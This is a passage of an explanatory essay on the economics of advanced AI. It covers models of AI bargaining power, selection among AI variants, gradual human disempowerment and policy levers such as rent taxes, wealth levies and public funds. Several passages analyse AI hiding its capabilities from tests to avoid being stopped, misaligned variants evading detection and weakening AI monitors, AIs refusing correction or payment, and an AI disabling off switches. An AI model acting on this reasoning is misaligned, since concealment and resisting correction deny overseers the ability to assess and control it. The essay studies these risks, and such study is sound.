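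People also need to know how capable an AI is to decide when to stop. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, and that such AIs aren't too common. If staying in use is worth 100 to the AI and tests catch half of all attempts to hide its abilities, the AI gains overall from hiding them as long as the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 50. The same is true of an aligned AI that values staying in use. Concealment is then not evidence of misalignment, and people can't tell from the tests which capable AIs are dangerous.

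### Which AI systems spread

So far the AI has been a single party, but developers copy, change and retire AI systems all the time. Mohseni assumes that variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share to humans, and a misaligned one leaves nothing but risks a penalty. Misaligned variants spread if

chance of detection × fraction of resources lost when detected < share that aligned variants leave to humans

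If aligned AI variants leave a quarter of their resources to humans and misaligned variants lose half of theirs when detected, a 60% detection rate is enough to stop misaligned variants from spreading, because their expected loss of 30% exceeds the 25% that aligned variants give up. At a 40% detection rate, the expected loss is only 20%, so misaligned variants spread. The more aligned variants leave to humans, the larger the expected penalty has to be.

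If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, misaligned variants weaken the monitoring as they spread. In the example with a 60% detection rate, the variants die out if they make up less than a sixth of the population and take over if they make up more.

One generous AI isn't enough to protect the human share of resources. When several AIs care about people, each benefits from what the others give and would rather leave the giving to them. The AIs that give the most also grow the slowest. Mohseni shows that if even one AI with resources cares too little about people, the human share eventually falls to its pre-AI level or below.

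In a simulation, he moves AI from dependence to independence in steps. If the mix of AI variants stays fixed, people fall below their pre-AI payoff three quarters of the way to independence. With moderately fast selection, this happens about halfway, and with fast selection, less than a third of the way. The exact points depend on his settings, and real selection may work differently. Developers choose which systems to keep and customers choose which to use, so the process resembles animal breeding more than natural selection.

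*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* predicts that most AI agents will act for people, because agents built to pursue their own survival would be risky and of little economic use. That is a good reason to doubt that companies would knowingly build many such agents. But a misaligned variant in Mohseni's sense doesn't have to be built for survival or look dangerous; it might do excellent work for its customers while using slightly more computing power than the work requires. Customers would have a reason to abandon it only if they could detect the extra computing.

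### People who undercut each other

Humans are also divided into separate parties. Suppose two countries can each supply the chips that an AI needs, and each would lose half its pre-AI payoff without a deal. Even if the AI depends completely on chips, it can get them from either country, so if one asks for 0.6, the other can win the contract by asking for 0.59. They keep undercutting each other until each would accept 0.32, which is what it would have without a deal.

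By contrast, competition between AIs to work with the same people raises the human share, but no higher than the value of human cooperation. That limit is half of all resources at an independence of 0.5 and a tenth at 0.9, which is less than the quarter that people need when s is 4.

A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the computing supply chain. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, the elite stays above its pre-AI payoff until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. The other 95% already need an AI with an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is 0.5. Mohseni notes that this gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, it wouldn't need any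 alignment at an independence of 0.5.

### Cheap humans, modest goals and binding laws

An AI economy might become so large that supporting everyone takes only a tiny fraction of it. Mohseni agrees that growth shrinks this fraction, but this gives an AI that doesn't care about people no reason to support them. Growth does help if the AI cares somewhat. If capability rises from 10 to 100 and s rises from 4 to 40, the minimum alignment stays at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.98. For s to keep rising with capability, people would have to need ever fewer resources, and technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point.

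The AI's goal might also be satiable. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips could leave the rest of the world to people. In Mohseni's model, 42% of the combinations of settings require near-perfect alignment, but none do if the value of the AI's goal doesn't grow with its capability. A satiable goal would therefore greatly weaken his conclusion. But it may be hard to give an AI such a goal. Gans cites Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be sure it had counted correctly, and might use up all resources on checking.

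Mohseni accepts that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm people who want only food, housing and other goods. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and correction can stop it from reaching even a modest goal. The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Suppose people value control and consumption equally, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and fully achieves its goal when nobody corrects it. If people with full control would correct it 10% of the time, it needs an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept their control. If they would correct it 90% of the time, it needs at least 0.64.

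If an AI that doesn't need people left them alone, they would keep what they had before AI even if bargaining failed. The AI would have to avoid both taking the resources people use and outbidding them for those resources. Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage is weakened by his exception for energy, which describes one way people could lose out without violence.

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, have survived even though most of their genes moved to the cell nucleus. Mohseni replies that the cell still needs them. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work. Farm animals survive because people control their breeding, but few people would want to live on those terms.

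The most practical objection is that laws could protect people. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, and alignment means how much that person or company cares about everyone else. If AI systems act for themselves, a law can restrain them by penalizing violations, but only while the penalty is large compared with what they can produce. The same limit applies to the argument that property rights for AI would keep the peace. A law could still bind after people had lost all other leverage, but only if an AI enforced it or developers built it into the AI as a constraint. People would then depend on the enforcing AI's alignment or on that constraint.

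Mohseni's weakest premise, which he assumes rather than derives, is that independence will keep rising with capability. An AI can excel at mathematics and still need people to mine copper and repair power lines. For independence to reach 1, machines would have to do all the work people do, including every step in making more machines, and that may never happen if new tasks for people keep appearing.

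### Losing influence without a fight

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without conflict. In their view, companies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. Companies needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work, these institutions can neglect people without weakening themselves.

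Changes in one area can worsen those in another. A state that depends on taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. AI also gives that state new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise against it. No AI has to seek power for this to happen, and Kulveit and his co-authors think that making each system do what its designer wants wouldn't be enough to stop the process. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that it could end in human extinction.

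The political part of the argument has some precedent. Mohseni cites research on oil wealth and democracy to support the view that states are less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes. His condition also fits this case well with the state in place of the AI, since a state that depends less on its citizens has less reason to leave them a large share.

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may lose their wages but argues that they will still own capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AIs do earn wages, competition between copies may keep those wages close to running costs, and governments can tax whatever is left. The post therefore considers it likely that a few humans will become extremely powerful, rather than that all humans will lose power. It also questions why the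 leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers could warn them. It guesses that, if technical alignment is solved, disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In the discussion below the post, co-authors on the paper reply that owning capital is less secure than it looks. Property rights depend on the state, and losing property is much worse for people without wages. A pensioner who loses her pension might starve, but someone who loses her savings and can still work won't. People can also keep formal authority but lose real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI could serve a ministry faithfully while the minister approved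 whatever it proposed.

Another reader objects that the British monarchy's loss of power looks like a violent takeover followed by peaceful surrenders. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later kings gave up powers partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones, which suggests that force and gradual change can work together.

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. If every owner has an AI that understands and pursues her interests, it is hard to see why owners as a group would lose control. But one of the co-authors expects safer systems to perform much worse, so that competition pushes companies towards systems that nobody fully trusts. Leaders might also knowingly accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI take over. Both sides expect people who own nothing to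 lose influence, and disagree mainly about whether owners will lose it too.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this scenario and similar ones leave out opposition. He notes that their feedback loops only make matters worse, as if society would slide into catastrophe without a serious fight. He expects some people to organise against AI, and others to organise in its defence, well before it can replace everyone. Expectations alone can cause a crisis, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a crisis caused by people's anticipation of superhuman AI, which wouldn't have to exist yet.

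This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends, although Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be or which side would win. Mohseni's model gives a reason to expect opposition early. People who foresee that they will soon have no leverage have the most to gain from using it now, by striking, voting or refusing to connect a data centre to the grid. *How to Count AIs* similarly responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But votes can restrain an AI company only as long as the officials who enforce the law can, and do, shut down its machines when the law requires it.

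## Policy levers

In 2018, Korinek listed three policies that governments could use in a race over scarce resources: paying every human a subsistence income, giving humans restricted property rights over some resources, which he called a human reservation, and steering technical progress. Since then, economists have worked out several taxes and ownership schemes that could pay for such policies or replace them. These measures differ in which quantity they change and how far anyone has tried them.

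| Lever | What it changes | Where it stood in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | What people receive | Finland ran a trial in 2017 and 2018 |
| Reserved land or energy | What people own and can keep | Proposal |
| Tax on rents | Who gets the income from land and other fixed inputs | Many local governments tax land, usually together with the buildings on it |
| Yearly levy on AI-held wealth | How fast AI's share of wealth grows | Proposal; company taxes come closest |
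| Public investment fund | Who owns capital | Alaska and Norway have one |
| Shares for every citizen | Who owns capital | A 2025 American law offers $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028 |
| Steering progress | How much human work is worth, and what people need to live | Proposal, though patents and business taxes already affect what firms invent |

### A guaranteed income and reserved resources

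Korinek noted that technology might reduce the subsistence income by making living cheaper. But the things poor people need most could become more expensive. Suppose someone spends half her money on housing and energy, while the official price index gives them a weight of one fifth. If housing and energy prices rise by 7% a year and other prices don't change, a payment that covers all her costs at first and then follows the index will cover only about 65% of them after 20 years. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest regularly adjusting the income to the prices of scarce resources.

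A government would also have to decide whether to require work in return for payments. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if people get meaning from their jobs, subsidising jobs may help them more than sending money. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, cite a narrower result, that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as structure in their day, or benefits for others, such as political stability.

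A reservation protects people from rising prices by letting them keep the resources themselves. For land, this means limiting AIs' ability to buy it. Energy gets used up, so Korinek and Stiglitz would give people a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

In Korinek's one-good economy, the land could feed a million people without machines. Those people need 56% of the land once machines do four times a human's work for the same upkeep, 21% once machines do ten times the work, and 2% once they do a hundred times the work.

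These figures assume that people rent out their land to machines and that the machines pay. If people had to farm the land themselves, a million of them would still need all of it. A small reservation could therefore feed everybody only while someone can collect the rent. A reservation that could manage without machines would have to be very large, which would give AI owners more reason to want it.

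### Taxing rents

On the island with fixed land, machines doubled the landowners' income from 50 to 100 tonnes and halved the wage to 0.25 tonnes. Suppose the government takes a quarter of the rent and divides those 25 tonnes among 100 workers who own no land. Each worker's income returns to 0.5 tonnes, the same as before the machines, and the landowners keep 75 tonnes, which is still more than they had then.

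A land tax leaves the harvest at 200 tonnes. Landowners can't make fewer plots, and they still earn most by renting each one to the highest bidder. Machine builders don't pay the tax, so they build as many machines as before. They would build fewer if machines were taxed.

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that machines that replace workers can leave everyone better off as long as governments can tax rents in this way. On the island, landowners gained 50 tonnes and workers lost 25, so up to half of what the government collected could be lost to administration or fraud without leaving anyone worse off. If redistribution wastes more than that, workers have good reason to oppose the machines.

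Sharing the gains from a new technology also requires markets to work reasonably well. Korinek and Stiglitz offer the Great Depression as a possible case where they didn't. Better farming methods drove down crop prices and farm incomes. Farmers couldn't borrow enough to move to the cities, and they bought fewer of the goods that city workers made, so both groups suffered. When a new technology makes the whole economy poorer like this, there are no gains to share.

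Even when compensation is possible, the winners may refuse to pay it. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that in a perfect insurance market, the winners would already have agreed to pay. If people could have insured themselves before they knew whether they would be inventors or workers, inventors would now owe workers money. Nobody could buy such a policy, and it would have been nearly impossible to describe the risk before anyone had thought of AI. On this view, redistribution makes up for the missing insurance.

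In practice, it is hard to tell rents from the returns that persuade people to invest. A chip factory built before a surge in demand earns a windfall, and taxing that windfall can't undo the factory. But if the same tax applies to the next factory, investors may decide not to build it. Natural resources can pose the same problem. The known deposits of rare earths are fixed at any moment, but companies find more if exploration is profitable.

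A cash-flow tax can separate the two in theory. Suppose the rate is 50% and a company spends $100 million on a data centre. It deducts the full cost at once, which saves it $50 million in tax, so it puts in only $50 million of its own money. A year later, the project returns $110 million and the company keeps half, or $55 million. It has earned 10% on its own money, the same as it would have without the tax. Ordinary investments remain as attractive as before, and the government gains only from projects with higher than ordinary returns.

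A tax on large profits can reduce the reward for taking risks unless the government also pays companies that make losses, which is hard to arrange. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and the tenth returns $12 billion, so the investors make 20% overall. A tax of half the winner's $11 billion profit would leave them with $6.5 billion of the $10 billion they put in, and investors who expected that would not have invested.

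Founders may respond less to taxes than investors do. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have behaved very differently if he had known in advance that the government would take half of everything he made above $10 billion.

### A levy on wealth that grows faster

Governments now raise much of their money by taxing work. American taxes come to about a quarter of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood's formula implies that no tax rate on wages could raise that much once labour's share of income drops below about 29%, assuming people work 0.5% less when their take-home pay falls by 1%.

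Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to taxes on consumption as wages lose importance. People who live off inherited shares pay these taxes too, and they aren't discouraged from saving, because the rate is the same whether they spend now or later. But an owner who never spends pays no consumption tax, so if AI systems, or companies that reinvest everything, hold most of the wealth, the government has to tax the wealth itself.

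Suppose a government takes a fraction t of all AI-held wealth every year and adds it to human wealth. As before, M and H are AI and human wealth, and gm and gh are their growth rates without the levy. AI wealth now grows at gm − t, and human wealth at gh + t × M/H. The division of wealth stops changing when these are equal:

gm − t = gh + t × M/H

Moving both terms with t to one side gives

t × (1 + M/H) = gm − gh

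Total wealth divided by human wealth is 1 + M/H, so

human share = t/(gm − gh)

If AI wealth grows by 10% a year and human wealth by 3%, a 2% annual levy on AI wealth, paid to humans, sustains a human share of 2/7, or about 29%. If AI holds 71.4 of every 100 units of wealth, it gains 7.14 and pays 1.43, so its wealth grows by 8%. Humans hold 28.6, gain 0.86 and receive 1.43, so their wealth also grows by 8%.

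| Yearly levy | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 7 points | Gap of 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 14% | 4% |
| 2% | 100% | 29% | 7% |
| 4% | 100% | 57% | 15% |

The initial split of wealth affects only how long the economy takes to reach its long-run split. If humans begin with 99% of all wealth, AI owns half after about 70 years without a levy and after about 108 years with a 2% levy.

The formula assumes that nobody reacts to the levy. Suppose the levy discourages investment, so that AI wealth grows by only 8% a year before the levy is taken. The gap shrinks to 5 points and the human share rises to 40%, but both sides now grow by 6% a year instead of 8%. If total wealth starts out the same, after about 18 years people are poorer than they would have been with the smaller share and faster growth.

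People may also spend all the money, in which case their own wealth keeps growing at 3% and their share of the total falls towards zero. Their income still grows, because 2% of AI wealth is a larger sum each year. But they own hardly any of what produces that income, so they would depend entirely on the next payment.

Korinek and Lockwood model this kind of dependence with an AI that owns all capital and people who live on a tax on it. The government therefore has to choose between taking more now and letting the capital grow. In the simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, however fast the AI's capital grows. With a more realistic description of how people weigh the present against the future, and untaxed capital that grows by 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%. The 11% rate gives people much more at first, but from about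 the fourteenth year the 4% rate would pay them more each year.

Wealth can also move abroad. If half of all AI wealth always escapes the levy, a 2% rate works like a 1% rate and the human share settles at 14%. The untaxed portion is unlikely to stay at half, however, because untaxed wealth grows faster. Suppose a tenth is untaxed at the start and grows by 10% a year, while the rest grows by 8% after the levy. Even if no owner moves any more wealth abroad, about half is untaxed after 120 years, and the human share keeps falling. Trammell and Patel therefore think that after full automation, only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital or its income could keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become far more generous than they have been.

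### How much redistribution would it take?

A falling labour share need not require enormous transfers if the economy grows enough. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), Alex Tabarrok estimates the transfer that would keep workers' total income after ten years at the level it would have reached without AI. He assumes that an economy without AI grows by 2% a year per person and pays 60% of its income to workers. His three cases sketch what different camps expect.

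| View of AI | Yearly growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces some work, raises output little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| Also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

The last case has the lowest labour share, but its transfer is about the size of American federal payroll taxes, which raise 6% of GDP. The size of the transfer depends heavily on the growth rate. If labour's share fell to 22.9%, the same calculation gives a transfer of 22% of GDP at 5% annual growth and 37% at 2%. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if whatever replaces workers also makes the economy grow very fast.

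In Patel's conversation with Imas and Trammell, Trammell says growth could be too slow to pay for the damage from displacing workers, but he thinks this would happen only in a narrow set of circumstances, where the machines were barely cheaper than the workers they replaced. He expects that technology good enough to cause mass displacement would also make output grow quickly.

Tabarrok would make part of the transfer by cutting taxes on work and raising taxes on consumption. In a later post, he calculates that when labour's share is 45%, each dollar moved this way leaves workers 55 cents better off, because they save a dollar in payroll tax and pay 45 cents of the new consumption tax. As labour's share falls, workers gain more from each dollar moved, but there is less payroll tax to cut. If payroll taxes are 6% of GDP when workers earn 60% of it, then at the same rate they are about 2.3%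 when workers earn 22.9%. Replacing them entirely with a consumption tax would then give workers a net gain of about 1.8% of GDP, a third of what they need in the last row of the table.

Compensating workers as a group also leaves out losses within the group. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, workers' total income hardly changes, but restoring wages in cognitive occupations to what they would have been without AI takes about 9% of GDP. The economists say compensation on this scale for technological change has no precedent. Tabarrok answers that governments have moved large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP after abolition. But both payments were temporary, and the British one went to people with great political influence.

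The government would also need to know whom to pay. Patel asks whether voters would accept a $200,000 cheque each year for a laid-off software engineer when many people in work earn far less. A universal payment avoids the question but costs more. If all the losses fall on a third of adults, paying every adult enough to cover that group's average loss costs three times as much as paying only that third.

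### Spreading ownership

Transfers raise people's incomes but leave capital with its owners. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens.

Under a universal basic income, citizens control capital only by voting for the government that taxes and regulates companies. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it can vote at company meetings. If a company moves abroad, the state still receives dividends, whereas it might lose tax revenue. Under universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves and receive the dividends directly. Trammell and Ho add an extreme version in which each citizen also gets a switch that can shut down some of the machines.

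People who own shares directly don't always have more influence than people who own them through a fund. A democratic fund with 10% of a company can make the company's managers listen, whereas millions of people with a few shares each may never agree on what to demand. Non-voting shares give their owners income but no say in how the company is run.

Alaska's sovereign wealth fund pays dividends to residents, and Norway's helps pay for public services. Both show that a state can hold capital for its citizens for decades, though neither was set up to deal with AI.

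To replace the largest transfer in Tabarrok's table, a fund would need to own about 7% of all capital and land. With a labour share of 22.9%, it would receive about 7% of the remaining 77.1%, or 5.3% of total income. But if it paid out everything, its share would shrink as the economy grew. If capital returned 15% a year and the economy grew by 10%, the fund would have to reinvest two thirds of its income to keep its share, so it would need to own about 21% to make the same payments.

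The kind of assets the fund or the citizens own also matters. Trammell and Patel report that a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. Even an index fund of listed companies could miss much of the growth, because privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, and many of the newest AI companies are private. The American children's accounts are also small. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 after 18 years, which then yields $120 a year.

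There are reasons to give people shares rather than cash they could use to buy shares. Some would save too little because they are used to living on wages, and others might expect the payments to continue for ever. Trammell and Ho also suggest that widely held capital protects everyone, including people who own none, because it keeps a few owners from dominating politics. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than individuals can.

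These arguments also support stopping people from selling their shares or borrowing against future payments. In the model of patient and impatient households, the impatient end up with nothing because they can borrow without limit. But a ban would prevent someone who needs an operation from selling her shares to pay for it.

Companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, which is called a windfall clause. Korinek and Lockwood see such promises and public shareholdings as a kind of insurance, because they pay most if AI transforms the economy, when wages and the taxes on them are disappearing. If AI disappoints, they pay little, but people still have their wages.

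### Steering technical progress

A company that buys a machine considers the wages it will save, but has no reason to consider that the machine slightly lowers the wages of workers elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that when compensating those workers is costly, a government may do better to discourage such machines, even though the economy then produces less.

On the island with fixed land, suppose the government charges 0.05 tonnes a year for each machine. A machine now costs 0.3 tonnes a year instead of 0.25, so the islanders stop building at about 178 machines instead of 300. The wage rises from 0.25 to 0.3 tonnes, and if the workers also share the tax revenue, they have 0.39 tonnes each. That raises their incomes by more than half, mostly at the landowners' expense, and reduces the food left after machine upkeep from 125 tonnes to about 122. A tax on rent could have raised workers'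 incomes as much without reducing the food supply, so the machine tax makes sense only where taxing rent is difficult.

Governments can also change how long patents last. A longer patent gives inventors more reason to develop machines that replace workers, but it delays the moment when anyone can copy the machines and prices fall. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers can accept longer patents if a tax on capital raises enough to compensate them for lower wages, as long as investors don't respond to the tax by cutting the supply of capital too much.

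Governments could also stop letting companies deduct interest from their taxable profits, which would make labour-saving equipment more expensive. Carbon taxes would encourage inventors to save energy instead of labour. In education and health care, governments decide directly how many people to employ and what to pay them, and higher public wages tend to push up private ones.

The case against steering gets stronger as machines improve. Suppose a machine's upkeep on the island falls to 0.01 tonnes. Without a tax, the wage also falls to 0.01 tonnes, but the islanders have about 2,500 tonnes to eat after upkeep. To keep the wage at the 0.4 tonnes a person needs, the government would have to tax each machine 0.39 tonnes. The islanders would then build only about 56 machines and have about 124 tonnes to eat, 95% less than without the tax. A tax of less than 2% on rent would instead give every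 worker the same 0.4 tonnes.

Korinek and Lockwood also conclude, based on Korinek's newer research with Stiglitz, that steering technology towards human work becomes ineffective once that work has lost most of its value. At best, steering can help during the transition.

Even then, officials would have to guess what an invention will do. A program that reads X-rays may let a hospital treat more patients with the same staff or the same patients with fewer staff, and its inventor may not know which. If only one country taxes such programs, it may also start importing the services they provide.

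Governments can also support research that makes food, housing and medicine cheaper or less dependent on scarce land and energy, a different kind of steering that stays useful after wages have collapsed. In Korinek's model, such research lowers human upkeep, which improves people's position whether they live on wages, rent or transfers. If a person on the island needed 0.2 tonnes instead of 0.4, the tax needed to support her would fall by half.

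### Who would collect the money?

A tax on AI owners raises only as much as the government can make them pay. Another worry is that institutions will neglect people they no longer need. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that the same AI that makes these people unnecessary also makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. A government that no longer needs workers might keep their payments in place but let them shrink year by year.

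Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Rich countries make large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, although few people consider their work valuable. Rich taxpayers also enforce taxes on one another, because each helps fund the courts that would punish any of them for cheating. This is evidence that people don't have to be productive to receive support. But pensioners vote, and most younger people expect to be old one day. The owner of a million robots has no similar reason to expect to live on a basic income.

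The levers also differ in how often somebody has to enforce them. A basic income and a levy on AI wealth need a working tax office every year, and its staff may come to rely on AI systems from the companies they are taxing. Shares need to be transferred only once, but their owners still need courts that can force a company to pay dividends. A reservation needs someone to keep intruders out. Steering, if it succeeds, leaves people with work that others need, so they can still strike.

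The AI in Korinek and Lockwood's model pays its 4% without resistance, but in Mohseni's model, a fully independent AI would stop paying if it cared little about people and had nothing to fear from them.

The off switches are an answer to this problem because an owner who can stop some of the machines can cause losses, much as strikers do now, even if nobody needs her work. Trammell and Ho warn that fitting critical infrastructure with ways to destroy it would carry immense risks if done badly. A thief or a foreign army might use the switches, and a capable AI would have a reason to disable them.

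### Acting before wages fall

The cost of a public stake in AI depends on when the government buys it. A tenth of all AI costs 0.1% of all wealth while AI makes up 1% of that wealth, but 5% once AI makes up half. If sellers already expect AI to grow that much, today's price will reflect it, and the public gets a bargain only if AI does better than investors predicted. Even at a fair price, the shares pay off in the scenario where people most need the money.

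In theory, an unexpected one-off tax on existing wealth is very efficient, because it can't discourage saving that has already happened. But after the first one, investors will expect another, which would discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood set such taxes aside for this reason, and because many people would regard them as expropriation.

A slow change may be politically harder to handle than a fast one. In the conversation with Patel, Imas notes that governments spent money quickly during the pandemic, and he expects that a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would also be treated as an emergency. Automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators more slowly, between 1920 and 1940, and many of the women who lost these jobs ended up in worse-paid work. When jobs disappear that gradually, there may never be a vote to set up a fund or a levy.

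*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) recommends watching research breakthroughs, new products, the use of AI at work and financial markets for signs of what is coming. It doesn't list wages, which would give little warning because in Korinek's simulations with Suh they rise until shortly before they drop. A government that waited for that drop would be writing its tax laws just as its citizens lost the bargaining power their work had given them.
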